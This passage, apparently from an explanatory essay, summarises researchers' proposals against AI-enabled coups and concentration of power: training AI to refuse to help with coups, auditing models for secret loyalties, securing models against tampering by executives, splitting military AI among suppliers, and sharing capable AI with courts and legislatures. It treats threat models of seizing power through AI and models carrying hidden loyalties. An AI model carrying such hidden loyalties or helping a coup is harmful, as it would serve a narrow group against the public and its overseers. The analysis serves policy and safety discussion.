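Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to audit them for secret loyalties. AI companies' security should be strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering with models. Governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so dividing an army between two or three commanders would not prevent one by itself. The other units would also have to be able and willing to intervene.

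They also recommend giving several independent bodies access to the most capable AI. A legislature or a court could then question a government's plans using AI as capable as the government's own. This appears to conflict with keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The conflict is smaller if only a few accountable institutions get access, rather than everyone, and if their models still refuse to help with biological weapons.

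Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy, since a few companies that controlled most of the world's AI could deny it to firms or whole countries that displeased them. Drago and Laine favour AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them, and they also favour technical defences that do not require a central authority. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy and the state. Competition and widespread access to AI would make it harder for one person to seize power, but would do little to stop companies from replacing their managers, because competition drives companies to replace them.

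Powerful people would have to accept most of these checks, and a determined leader could remove some of them on his way to power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that leaders have good reason to agree to the checks now, while no leader knows who would be in a position to stage a coup. That reason weakens for any president or company head who begins to think he will be in that position.
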